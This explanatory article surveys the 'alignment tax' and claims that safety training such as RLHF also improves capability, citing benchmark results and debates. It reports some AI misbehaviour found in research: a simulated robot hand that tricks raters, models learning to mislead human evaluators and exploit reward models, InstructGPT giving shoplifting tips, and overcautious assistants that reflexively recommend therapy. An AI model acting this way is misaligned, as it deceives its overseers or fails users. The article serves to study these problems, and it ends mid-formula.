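# Safety techniques claimed to also improve AI capabilities, and how the claims held up

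## What an alignment tax is, and what it means for one to be negative

An alignment tax is the performance, time or money that developers lose by making an AI system safe, compared with a stated alternative that they do not make safe. For years researchers mostly assumed that the tax was positive, so a developer in a race would be tempted to skip safety. The tax is negative when a safety method makes a model more capable as well as safer. From 2022 on, AI laboratories presented several of their methods as doing this, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote of an "alignment bonus" in a 2022 paper. Laboratories and researchers have made such claims for training on human feedback, rewards for each step of a model's reasoning, reasoning written out in readable text, training on written principles, and debate or critique between models.

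If a safety method really does make the product better too, even a company with no interest in safety will adopt it. But if only the capability gain is real, the method speeds up AI development under a safety label. Critics call this safetywashing, which means presenting an improvement in general capability as progress in safety.

### Base models, post-training and benchmarks

A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. A base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training. They show it examples of good answers, adjust it towards answers people prefer, and reward it for solving problems correctly. Safety training is the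 part of post-training meant to prevent harmful outputs, for instance by teaching the model to refuse a request for help with a weapon. Developers often mix it with the rest of post-training, in the same stage and sometimes in the same data, so its separate effect is hard to see.

Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, is typical.

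### Early uses of the term

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, in a proposition now on the Alignment Forum as *aligning adds time*. One project hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky argued that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He supported this mostly with analogies, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software written almost without bugs at 100 times the usual cost per line.

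Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having a competent one, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano (2019) posted the slides that October in *AI alignment landscape*, and the researcher Rohin Shah described the term in a comment as "extra technical cost for safety".

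Christiano saw two ways to respond, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises. One is to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers to accept it or by helping groups of them coordinate so that no one loses by accepting it. The other is to reduce the tax, either by improving algorithms that are already easy to align until they can compete, or by making the algorithms that developers already use easier to align. Zero is the natural minimum in this picture. LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* gives "No Tax" as the best case, since nobody would then have a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and "Max Tax" as the worst, where aligning the system removes all of its performance.

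Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided alignment taxes into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the system can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. Claims of a negative tax are nearly always about performance. A method can raise benchmark scores and still take months of work, and a developer deciding whether to use it will consider both. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) explicitly measures a technique's tax by both how complicated it is to implement and how much capability the model loses, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when both are low.

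### The formula, and where a tax could come from

For performance the arithmetic is simple:

**tax = benchmark score before safety training − benchmark score after it**

The alignment tax is positive if a model's benchmark score falls after safety training and negative if it rises. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, using the pretrained model as the baseline and a suite of general tests as the benchmark.

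They also offer a partial explanation of why the number is often positive. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces some measure of error. Call the gradient of the safety error *g*_safe and the gradient of the error on a general skill, such as coding, *g*_skill. A safety step of size η then changes the coding error by roughly

**−η ⟨*g*_skill, *g*_safe⟩**

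The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients. It is negative when the gradients conflict, in which case each step towards safety makes the model a little worse at coding, and the losses add up to a tax. When the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and the same step improves both safety and coding, which amounts to a small negative tax. The mathematics allows either sign. Sun and colleagues propose removing from each safety step whatever part lies along the skill gradients, so that the inner product is zero. To a first approximation this prevents the harm, but it would also remove any benefit to those skills. They also list poor data, badly specified objectives, excessive refusals and quirks of the benchmarks among the other possible causes of a tax.

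Whether the alignment tax comes out positive or negative can depend on which model counts as "before" alignment, and the formula doesn't specify one. Sun and colleagues define the "before" model as one trained on next-word prediction, but their experiments use Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which their makers had already post-trained.

### Three baselines

In an invented example, a base model scores 60 on some benchmark. Its developers train one copy only to be helpful, and it scores 72. They train another copy to be helpful and harmless, and it scores 70. The safe version has a bonus of 10 compared with the base model, but a tax of 2 compared with the helpful-only version. Both figures are correct, so the developers could report the bonus while a critic reports the tax. If the developers could have reached 73 with a different method for the same money, the tax compared with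 that method is 3.

| Baseline | What the comparison tells a developer | Invented score | Result for a safe model scoring 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untouched base model | Whether the whole of post-training helped | 60 | Bonus of 10 |
| The same training without its safety part | What the safety part cost or added | 72 | Tax of 2 |
| The best rival method at equal cost | Whether the budget could have bought more | 73 | Tax of 3 |

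Of the three baselines, the base model makes safety training look best. It follows instructions so badly that almost any competent post-training will beat it on tasks that depend on following them, and any safety training included in that post-training gets some of the credit, whether or not it helped.

The cleanest test of safety training compares a model with a version trained the same way but without the safety part. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to study how the alignment tax varies between languages. A model may give poor answers in some language because of safety training, or because it was never good at that language, and the comparison separates the two explanations. Laboratories seldom release helpful-only versions of their leading models, so outsiders can rarely run the test on the models where it would matter most.

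The equal-cost comparison is closest to the decision a company faces, and its result depends on the alternative being compared. *QA-LIGN* (2025) trains a model for safety by grading its answers against questions drawn from written principles. On GSM8K, the resulting model beat an "uncensored" baseline by 4.09%. It also beat a model trained for the same 100 steps with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, by nearly 2%. Against a DPO model trained for 800 steps, the difference was within 0.15%. The result is therefore a clear bonus, a smaller bonus or roughly nothing, depending on the comparison. Even the 100-step comparison only roughly equalizes cost, since a step of one method may need more computing than a step of the other.

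Some papers use the term for something else. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), the "safety tax" is a difference in refusal rates. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of culturally sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, a tax of 11.5 points, which can't be compared with a change in a mathematics score. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as general performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably sacrifice", which rules out a negative tax by definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable, which seems better because whether the tax is positive or negative is in dispute.

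### The argument for seeking negative taxes

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, makes the fullest argument that researchers should look for negative taxes. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), which the company wrote partly in response to its own survey of alignment researchers, starts from the premise that enormous sums of money are driving the development of more capable AI and no one is going to stop it. If so, a method with no tax is only second best, because competition gives developers no particular reason to adopt it. Developers would adopt a method on their own if it made systems both safer and more capable. In the company's view, the ideal technique would eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI and improve capabilities so much that anyone trying to build advanced AI had to use it.

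AE Studio did not claim that anyone had found such a technique. It called its examples weak compared with the ideal and acknowledged that safetywashing was a real danger. Its main example was RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to produce outputs that get high scores from a second model trained on people's preferences. The leading laboratories had all adopted RLHF, and AE Studio thought they did so because they had to compete, probably not because they were concerned about catastrophe. AE Studio also cited OpenAI's o1 models and, more speculatively, "prosocial" designs in which an AI's own goals would include the interests of others. As general evidence, it observed that GPT-4 was far more useful and aligned than its base model.

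One commenter criticized that last comparison, which uses the most favorable baseline. An AI that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so usefulness and alignment are nearly the same thing in this setting. The commenter's example of a real tax was a base model that sometimes writes professional-looking code with a deliberate backdoor, and a trained version that reliably writes code without backdoors but of beginner quality. GPT-4 could be more pleasant to use than its base model and still have a loss of that kind.

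One commenter argued at greater length that an alignment tax can't be lower than zero. Suppose an AI agent thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Its designers can have it consider whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only whether the action will work, so the ethical check has a small positive tax, even though thinking ahead makes the agent more capable. The commenter applied the same reasoning to RLHF, arguing that capability would probably go up if the people giving feedback were told to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness.

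AE Studio replied that developers can use some techniques, such as thinking ahead, for either safety or capabilities, while other techniques improve both by their nature. It put RLHF in the second group, and thought it a stretch to count refusals as a lack of capability when RLHF accounts for so much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. This does not really answer the objection. In the invented example, AE Studio is referring to the rise from 60 to 70, and the commenter to the fall from 72 to 70. RLHF improves both by its nature only if developers cannot drop the harmlessness training and keep the rest, and the commenter had just described how to do that.

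Another commenter argued that if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability, money spent on alignment is a positive tax regardless of the benchmark results. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective route to certain capabilities. That is possible, but showing it requires comparing each technique with the best alternative.

The commenter who raised the broadest objection accepted the capability gains but denied that they were grounds for optimism. Alignment research might make AI more useful on average while leaving a safe version of very powerful AI harder to build than a dangerous one. If human feedback improves every assistant on the market, careless developers benefit along with careful ones, and the gap between the nearest safe system and the nearest dangerous system can stay the same. The commenter thought it "way too hasty"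 to call this situation optimistic. AE Studio conceded the point, but said it was celebrating only techniques that inherently improve both safety and capabilities, which would draw ambitious developers away from methods offering similar power without the safety. This dispute, too, depends on whether the useful part of a technique can be separated from the safe part. If it can, competition will favour developers who keep only the useful part.

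In a more theoretical exchange about very advanced agents, a commenter argued that an agent pursuing one goal must do worse at it if it also has to serve a second. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, replied that this was the reason to build other people's interests into the agent's own goal from the start. He also suspected that many social skills may require such a design anyway. The design avoids the conflict by changing the agent's goal, but Rosenblatt's reply doesn't show that an agent built this way would match a selfish one at selfish tasks.

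One critic disputed that RLHF makes models safer, arguing that it teaches them to avoid actions people can recognise as bad, and so makes a model look aligned whether or not the deeper problem has gone away. AE Studio called the claim that RLHF makes alignment worse "empirically false" for current models, which by default do not explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asks. Both sides could be right about different models or different dangers, and a benchmark score cannot resolve the disagreement.

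A claim of a negative tax therefore needs two separate tests. One checks whether the capability gain lasts in larger models and against stricter baselines than the base model. The other checks whether the safety gain lasts under stronger attacks and in searches for failures that the original tests could not detect.

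## Training on human feedback: the gain in performance

Two papers from 2022 supply much of the evidence that RLHF makes models more capable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, its large base model from 2020, into an assistant called InstructGPT. People much preferred InstructGPT's answers, and the model lost little performance on standard benchmarks, but OpenAI did not claim a net gain on them. Anthropic made a stronger claim in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which applied RLHF to a range of models and reported an alignment bonus for the larger ones.

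### How the training works

OpenAI's procedure has three steps, and later researchers have often taken it as the standard recipe.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, called labelers, who wrote the answer a good assistant would give to each of about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Customers had typed most of the prompts into earlier versions of the model, and the labelers made up others.

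Next, people compare answers. The model wrote between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a labeler ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields a lot of data. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

**−log σ( *r*(x, y₁) − *r*(x, y₂) )**

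Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the labeler preferred, y₂ is the other answer and *r* is the reward model's score. The logistic function σ turns the gap between the two scores into the predicted probability that a labeler prefers y₁. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y₁ scores one point higher and 88% when it scores two points higher. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so no reward model could have predicted all their choices.

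The last step is reinforcement learning, and it needs no new human labels. The model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In full, the training maximizes

**E[ *r*(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]**

E is an average, taken over prompts and answers in the first part and over pieces of ordinary text z in the second. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the supervised fine-tuned model that training started from.

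The term *r*(x, y) is the reward. The term with β penalizes drift from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and becomes less reliable as answers become less like those in its training data. Bai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by splitting their comparison data in half, training a separate reward model on each half, and then training an assistant against one of the two. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave increasingly higher scores than the other. From that point, the assistant was partly learning to exploit quirks of the reward model it was trained against.

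OpenAI set β at 0.02. If the trained model gives every token (a word or a piece of one) in a 100-token answer twice the probability that the starting model did, the logarithm is about 69 and the penalty is about 1.4 points of reward. That would cancel the advantage of an answer that labelers would choose four times out of five. Labelers gave poor ratings both when OpenAI removed the penalty and when it raised β to 2.

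The γ term rewards the model for continuing to predict the kind of ordinary text GPT-3 learned from. OpenAI added it after the first RLHF models scored lower than GPT-3 on benchmarks, and set γ at 27.8. "InstructGPT" usually means the version with this term.

Training the largest InstructGPT on human feedback took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.

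### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Labelers preferred the answers of the 175B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. GPT-3 is a base model, so Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with improved versions of GPT-3. When they gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples of instruction-following, labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models in 78% and 79% of comparisons, respectively.

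The best-known result is that labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. They were judging answers to customers' prompts, nearly half of which asked the model to generate some kind of text, and they preferred InstructGPT because it did what the prompts asked. The small model was still less knowledgeable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 56% and GPT-3 scored 79%, when both had worked examples in the prompt. On DROP, which asks questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, they scored 24 and 35.

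RLHF without the pretraining term clearly lowered benchmark scores. The table gives scores for the 175B models. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction, and a few-shot prompt adds several solved examples.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
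| | Few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | Few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the few-shot losses. HellaSwag scores ended slightly above GPT-3's, while translation scores stayed about three points below. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well. When Ouyang and colleagues raised its coefficient, β, to 100 times the usual value in the 1.3B model, scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not recover, and the reward fell a lot. Keeping the model close to the original evidently does not replace continued training on pretraining text, though adding that text doubled the training time.

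Zero-shot DROP is the exception. Its score fell by almost half and did not recover. Reinforcement learning probably didn't cause the drop, because a model trained only on the demonstrations scored 15.8. Part of the loss may come from how DROP is scored. It measures the overlap between the model's output and a short target such as "25 to 44", so an assistant that replies in a full sentence loses points even when its answer is correct. Most of the loss disappears when the prompt includes solved examples, which show the expected form.

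Some benchmark scores rose. For example, the few-shot score on RTE, a test of whether one passage implies another, went from 61% to 77%. Ouyang and colleagues called the benchmark results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique" rather than presenting them as a bonus. Their stronger claim was that, for the tasks their customers wanted done, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

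### Anthropic's alignment bonus

Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises a model's abilities, and for large models their answer was "an almost-categorical no". They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. The method was simpler than OpenAI's. It used no human-written demonstrations or pretraining text, and its drift penalty was so small that they thought it might be unnecessary.

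The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school science, common sense and story completion, and each model was compared with the plain language model of the same size. Small models scored lower than their baselines. The 13B and 52B models scored higher on zero-shot tests and about the same on few-shot tests, except on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where even they did not improve. The effect changed from a loss to a gain at roughly 10 billion parameters, which led the team to warn that alignment research on small models alone could reach the wrong conclusions.

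Size may not fully explain the difference between small and large models. Nearly all the human feedback concerned conversations with 52B models, so the small models were learning from comparisons between answers unlike their own. Anthropic also listed the possible answers explicitly in multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. The gain at 52B remains, but these two factors may exaggerate the contrast with smaller models.

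The team found the same pattern in programming. They applied the ordinary RLHF training, which contained almost no code, to models already fine-tuned on Python. On HumanEval, where a model must complete a function from its description, the small models got worse and the large ones improved.

### Eliciting an ability or adding one

The difference between the zero-shot and few-shot results suggests what kind of gain this was. Solved examples show a model what task it faces and what form the answer should take. If RLHF had given the large models new knowledge or better reasoning, their scores should have risen with examples as well as without them. They rose only without. The simplest explanation is that the plain models could already answer the questions, and RLHF made the examples unnecessary. (A real gain that some forgetting happened to cancel out would look the same, so the scores cannot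 settle the matter alone.)

The programming results are similar. Bai and colleagues gave the code model, before RLHF, a prompt with a few sample conversations, including some about code, in which an assistant was helpful and honest. On HumanEval, the prompted model did slightly better than the RLHF model, which in turn did better than the code model without the prompt. The prompt takes almost no effort to write, so it is a strong rival to RLHF when the two are compared at equal resources.

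Anthropic had a model without RLHF write 64 answers to each prompt, then showed people only the answer that the reward model ranked highest. By a rough comparison, Anthropic's best RLHF models did about as well as this or better. A model without RLHF can therefore achieve much of what RLHF does if it generates 64 answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the best one.

Some evidence suggests that RLHF does more than concentrate a model on answers it could already produce. If that were all it did, the model without RLHF should catch up when both get many attempts. Bai and colleagues counted a HumanEval problem as solved if any of *k* attempts worked, and the 52B RLHF model stayed ahead of the plain code model up to *k* = 100, even after they chose the best sampling settings for each. They left open whether RLHF teaches new skills or focuses a model on a subset of its existing behavior,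 and suspected that the question might be ill-defined.

RLHF did not even fully elicit the abilities models already had. A model that follows instructions well should do as well with only an explanation of the task as a model without RLHF does with solved examples. Bai and colleagues wrote that they were "very far from achieving this level of performance". On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, RLHF closed a little less than half the gap.

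Training on human feedback is useful even when it only elicits abilities the base model already had. Most people who use an assistant type a question and expect an answer, without first writing five solved examples, so the training improved the performance they got. A skilled developer who could already get good work out of a base model gained much less.

### Helpfulness training and harmlessness training

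Labelers can reward a model for being useful, for being safe or for both. Bai and colleagues observed that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. During training, OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of safety when the two conflicted. The resulting model usually followed harmful instructions. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT offered tips, whereas GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions. Labelers' preference for InstructGPT is therefore good evidence that training for helpfulness makes a model more useful, but it provides little evidence about how much safety training reduces usefulness.

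Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, which the training then discouraged. The two sets of data conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other. Some early assistants learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought this happened because refusing is easy to learn, and because the data taught models what not to do but not how to respond well to a harmful request.

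When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred models trained only for helpfulness to models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which shows that harmlessness training made the models less helpful. This supports the commenter on AE Studio's essay who predicted that capability would go up if the people giving feedback ignored harmlessness. A smaller comparison with replies by professional writers is harder to reconcile with this result. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful-and-harmless model to the writers 56% of the time and the helpful-only model 51% of the time. The writers' prompts were mostly easy and innocuous, so harmlessness training had little opportunity to reduce helpfulness.

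The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was smaller in larger models. When the team gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight in training a reward model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. They still expected the conflict to persist, and thought caution might reduce performance "on the margin".

Anthropic's benchmark averages compare plain models with models trained for both goals, so they cannot show which goal produced the gain. Later work by Sun and colleagues gives a strong hint because it used safety data alone. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, their instruction-tuned baseline, on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then with DPO. In the table, IFEval measures whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, MMLU measures general knowledge, and StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests.

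| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.3 | 71.1 | 56.6 |
| After safety training | 43.3 | 69.0 | 99.9 |
| Averaged with the original model | 62.1 | 70.2 | 83.3 |
| With general training data mixed in | 59.2 | 66.7 | 75.7 |
| With conflicting gradients removed | 57.7 | 70.0 | 94.5 |

Safety training on its own did not improve performance here. Instruction-following, the ability that improved most in InstructGPT, fell by 24 points, while general knowledge barely changed. A researcher who tested only MMLU would have reported a loss of two points. The other model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost 12 points on IFEval and about one on MMLU.

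Each remedy gave up some safety to recover ability. Sun and colleagues propose removing the conflicting part of each gradient. Of the three remedies, this kept the most safety, and it recovered more than half of the lost instruction-following, and nearly all of it on Qwen. Their method took longer than plain supervised fine-tuning (2 hours 56 minutes against 1 hour 49 minutes), but less time than mixing in general data (4 hours 5 minutes).

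The most likely explanation for the 2022 results is that helpfulness training produced the performance gain and harmlessness training reduced it somewhat. The evidence for this is indirect because it combines different models, methods and years. A direct test would compare a large model's benchmark scores after helpfulness training alone with its scores after training for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

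### GPT-4 and calibration

A year later, OpenAI repeated the comparison on GPT-4, a much stronger system (GPT-4 Technical Report, 2023). On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams written for people, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's ability, and that its exam performance came mainly from pretraining.

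GPT-4 scored only 0.3 points higher with RLHF than without it, even though this comparison was the one most likely to show a gain. This is consistent with Anthropic's few-shot results. OpenAI also put worked examples in its prompts for multiple-choice exams, which made the format clear and left little for RLHF to elicit. The result counters the concern that RLHF would make a large model noticeably worse at exams, but it doesn't support the idea that RLHF made GPT-4 better at them.

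Post-training did make GPT-4's calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's average calibration error rose about tenfold, from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training. Accuracy scores don't show this loss because they measure only how many answers are right, not how sure the model was. The loss matters to anyone who uses a model's probabilities to decide when to trust it. It also complicates the idea of a purely beneficial technique, since good calibration is useful for both capability and safety.

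### Forgetting

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) later tracked how a model's existing skills changed during training. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model, to follow instructions, then ran RLHF on it with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model generated several answers to a prompt, and they trained it on the one with the highest reward. They compared the results with the instruction-tuned model just before RLHF, which is a stricter baseline than a base model.

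As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while scores on common-sense reasoning rose at first and then fell. Whether RLHF improved or worsened common-sense reasoning therefore depended on when the researchers stopped training. A developer who trains longer to please labelers more may train past the point where the benchmark gains were largest.

The most effective remedy they found was to average the model's parameters from before and after RLHF. This beat nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early and penalizing changes to the parameters. They also tried replaying pretraining text, as OpenAI had done, using up to four times as much of it as RLHF data, but averaging still did better on two of three benchmarks. They suspected that replay fell short because even this much text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

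Lin and colleagues then refined the method by averaging different layers in different proportions, and applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a public chat model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, its win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. Undoing part of the preference training had improved both the win rate and these other abilities, so some of the original tax had not contributed to the win rate. The researchers acknowledged that their method reduces the tax but doesn't eliminate it.

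### Loss of variety

Preference training also makes a model's answers more alike. Bai and colleagues observed that RLHF models have much lower entropy, meaning that they concentrate their probability on fewer possible continuations. Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain models to use a gendered word when completing sentences such as "The CEO was a". RLHF models were also worse at predicting text from the programming site Stack Overflow, although they were better at telling its popular answers from its unpopular ones. This narrowing is harmless or even helpful for someone who wants a single good answer, but it is a drawback for someone who wants twenty different ideas and for a developer who plans to train the model further, since reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes gives.

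The imitation stage can cause this damage before preference training begins. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate the preferred answers in a public set of feedback data. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning made the model's entropy collapse and led to what they call a severe alignment tax on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

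Their alternative borrows an idea from PPO. It compares the probability that the model now gives each token of the training text with the probability that a recent copy of the model gave it. Once the ratio of the two passes a limit, typically 1.2 or 1.28, that token has no further effect until the copy is updated. This limits how much any single update can change the model. The method preserved more of the model's general ability than ordinary fine-tuning did. Before DPO, it won 11.4% of judged comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while ordinary fine-tuning won 17.9%. After both models went through DPO, it won 36.4% and the ordinary method won 26.5%.

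Zhu and colleagues found similar losses in training unrelated to safety or human preferences. When they fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on long worked solutions to mathematics problems, its average on mathematics tests rose from 20 to 37, but its IFEval score fell from 78 to 33. With the limit on updates, the mathematics average reached 36 and IFEval fell only to 70. Forgetting is thus a general risk of fine-tuning on narrow data, and some of what researchers measure as an alignment tax would appear whatever the subject of that data. Better training methods can reduce that part of the tax without changing the safety goal.

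None of these later experiments directly tests Anthropic's claim about large models, because they use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the range where Bai and colleagues also found a tax. Parameter counts are an imperfect way to compare models from different years, since developers now train small models on far more text than in 2022. Sun and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, with mixed results. Safety training with DPO lowered IFEval by 6.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.2 at 3 billion and 1.1 at 7 billion, which fits the pattern Anthropic reported. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered it by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, with the largest loss in the largest model.

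## Training on human feedback: the gain in safety

RLHF's tax counts as negative only if RLHF also makes models safer. OpenAI tested whether it does in 2022 by comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 on invented facts, toxic language and social bias.

### What improved

The clearest gain was that InstructGPT invented facts less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing a document, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made something up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

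When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for something toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. The training seems mainly to have made the model better at following instructions, which helps with safety only if the user wants a safe answer.

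OpenAI did not train InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests, but the results of Sun and colleagues showed that such training can have a large effect. A fixed test like theirs gives less evidence of how a model responds to users who keep rewording a request until it works. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites many reports of such "jailbreaks" succeeding against models trained with RLHF.

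Some of InstructGPT's mistakes probably came from the feedback. OpenAI had told its labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When a prompt asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and mentioned that the pumpkin might be completely destroyed as one of several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned the labelers' preference for hedging.

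### Why approval and correctness come apart

RLHF directly maximizes only the score from a reward model that imitates human raters, so a high-scoring answer may not win a rater's approval or be correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that a mismatch between approval and correctness is more dangerous than one between the score and approval. Developers will notice after reading a few answers if a model has learned to write long, repetitive ones because the reward model happens to score them highly. But if it has learned to write wrong answers that look right, reading a few may not help, because developers can make the same mistakes as the raters.

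Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters watched a two-dimensional picture of the scene, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. Longer or more careful viewing would not have helped, because the picture lacked the information needed to tell the difference. In another case they cite, people had unlimited time to check summaries written by a model and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

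Their survey separates problems that better practice could solve within RLHF from fundamental ones, which require a different method or additional safeguards. Careless, biased or unrepresentative raters are a solvable problem. The fundamental problems include people's inability to judge difficult work well and a model's ability to mislead them. These two problems should matter more as models take on tasks that their raters could not do themselves.

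### When the reward rises and quality falls

Training a language model too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually makes its answers worse, an effect called overoptimization. Measuring this in detail would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a model. This "gold" model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how both the proxy and the gold model scored its answers.

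The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. To measure how far optimization had moved the language model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which is the average value of log(π/π₀), the quantity that InstructGPT's drift penalty is based on. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

**R(d) = d(α − βd)** for best-of-n sampling

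**R(d) = d(α − β log d)** for reinforcement learning

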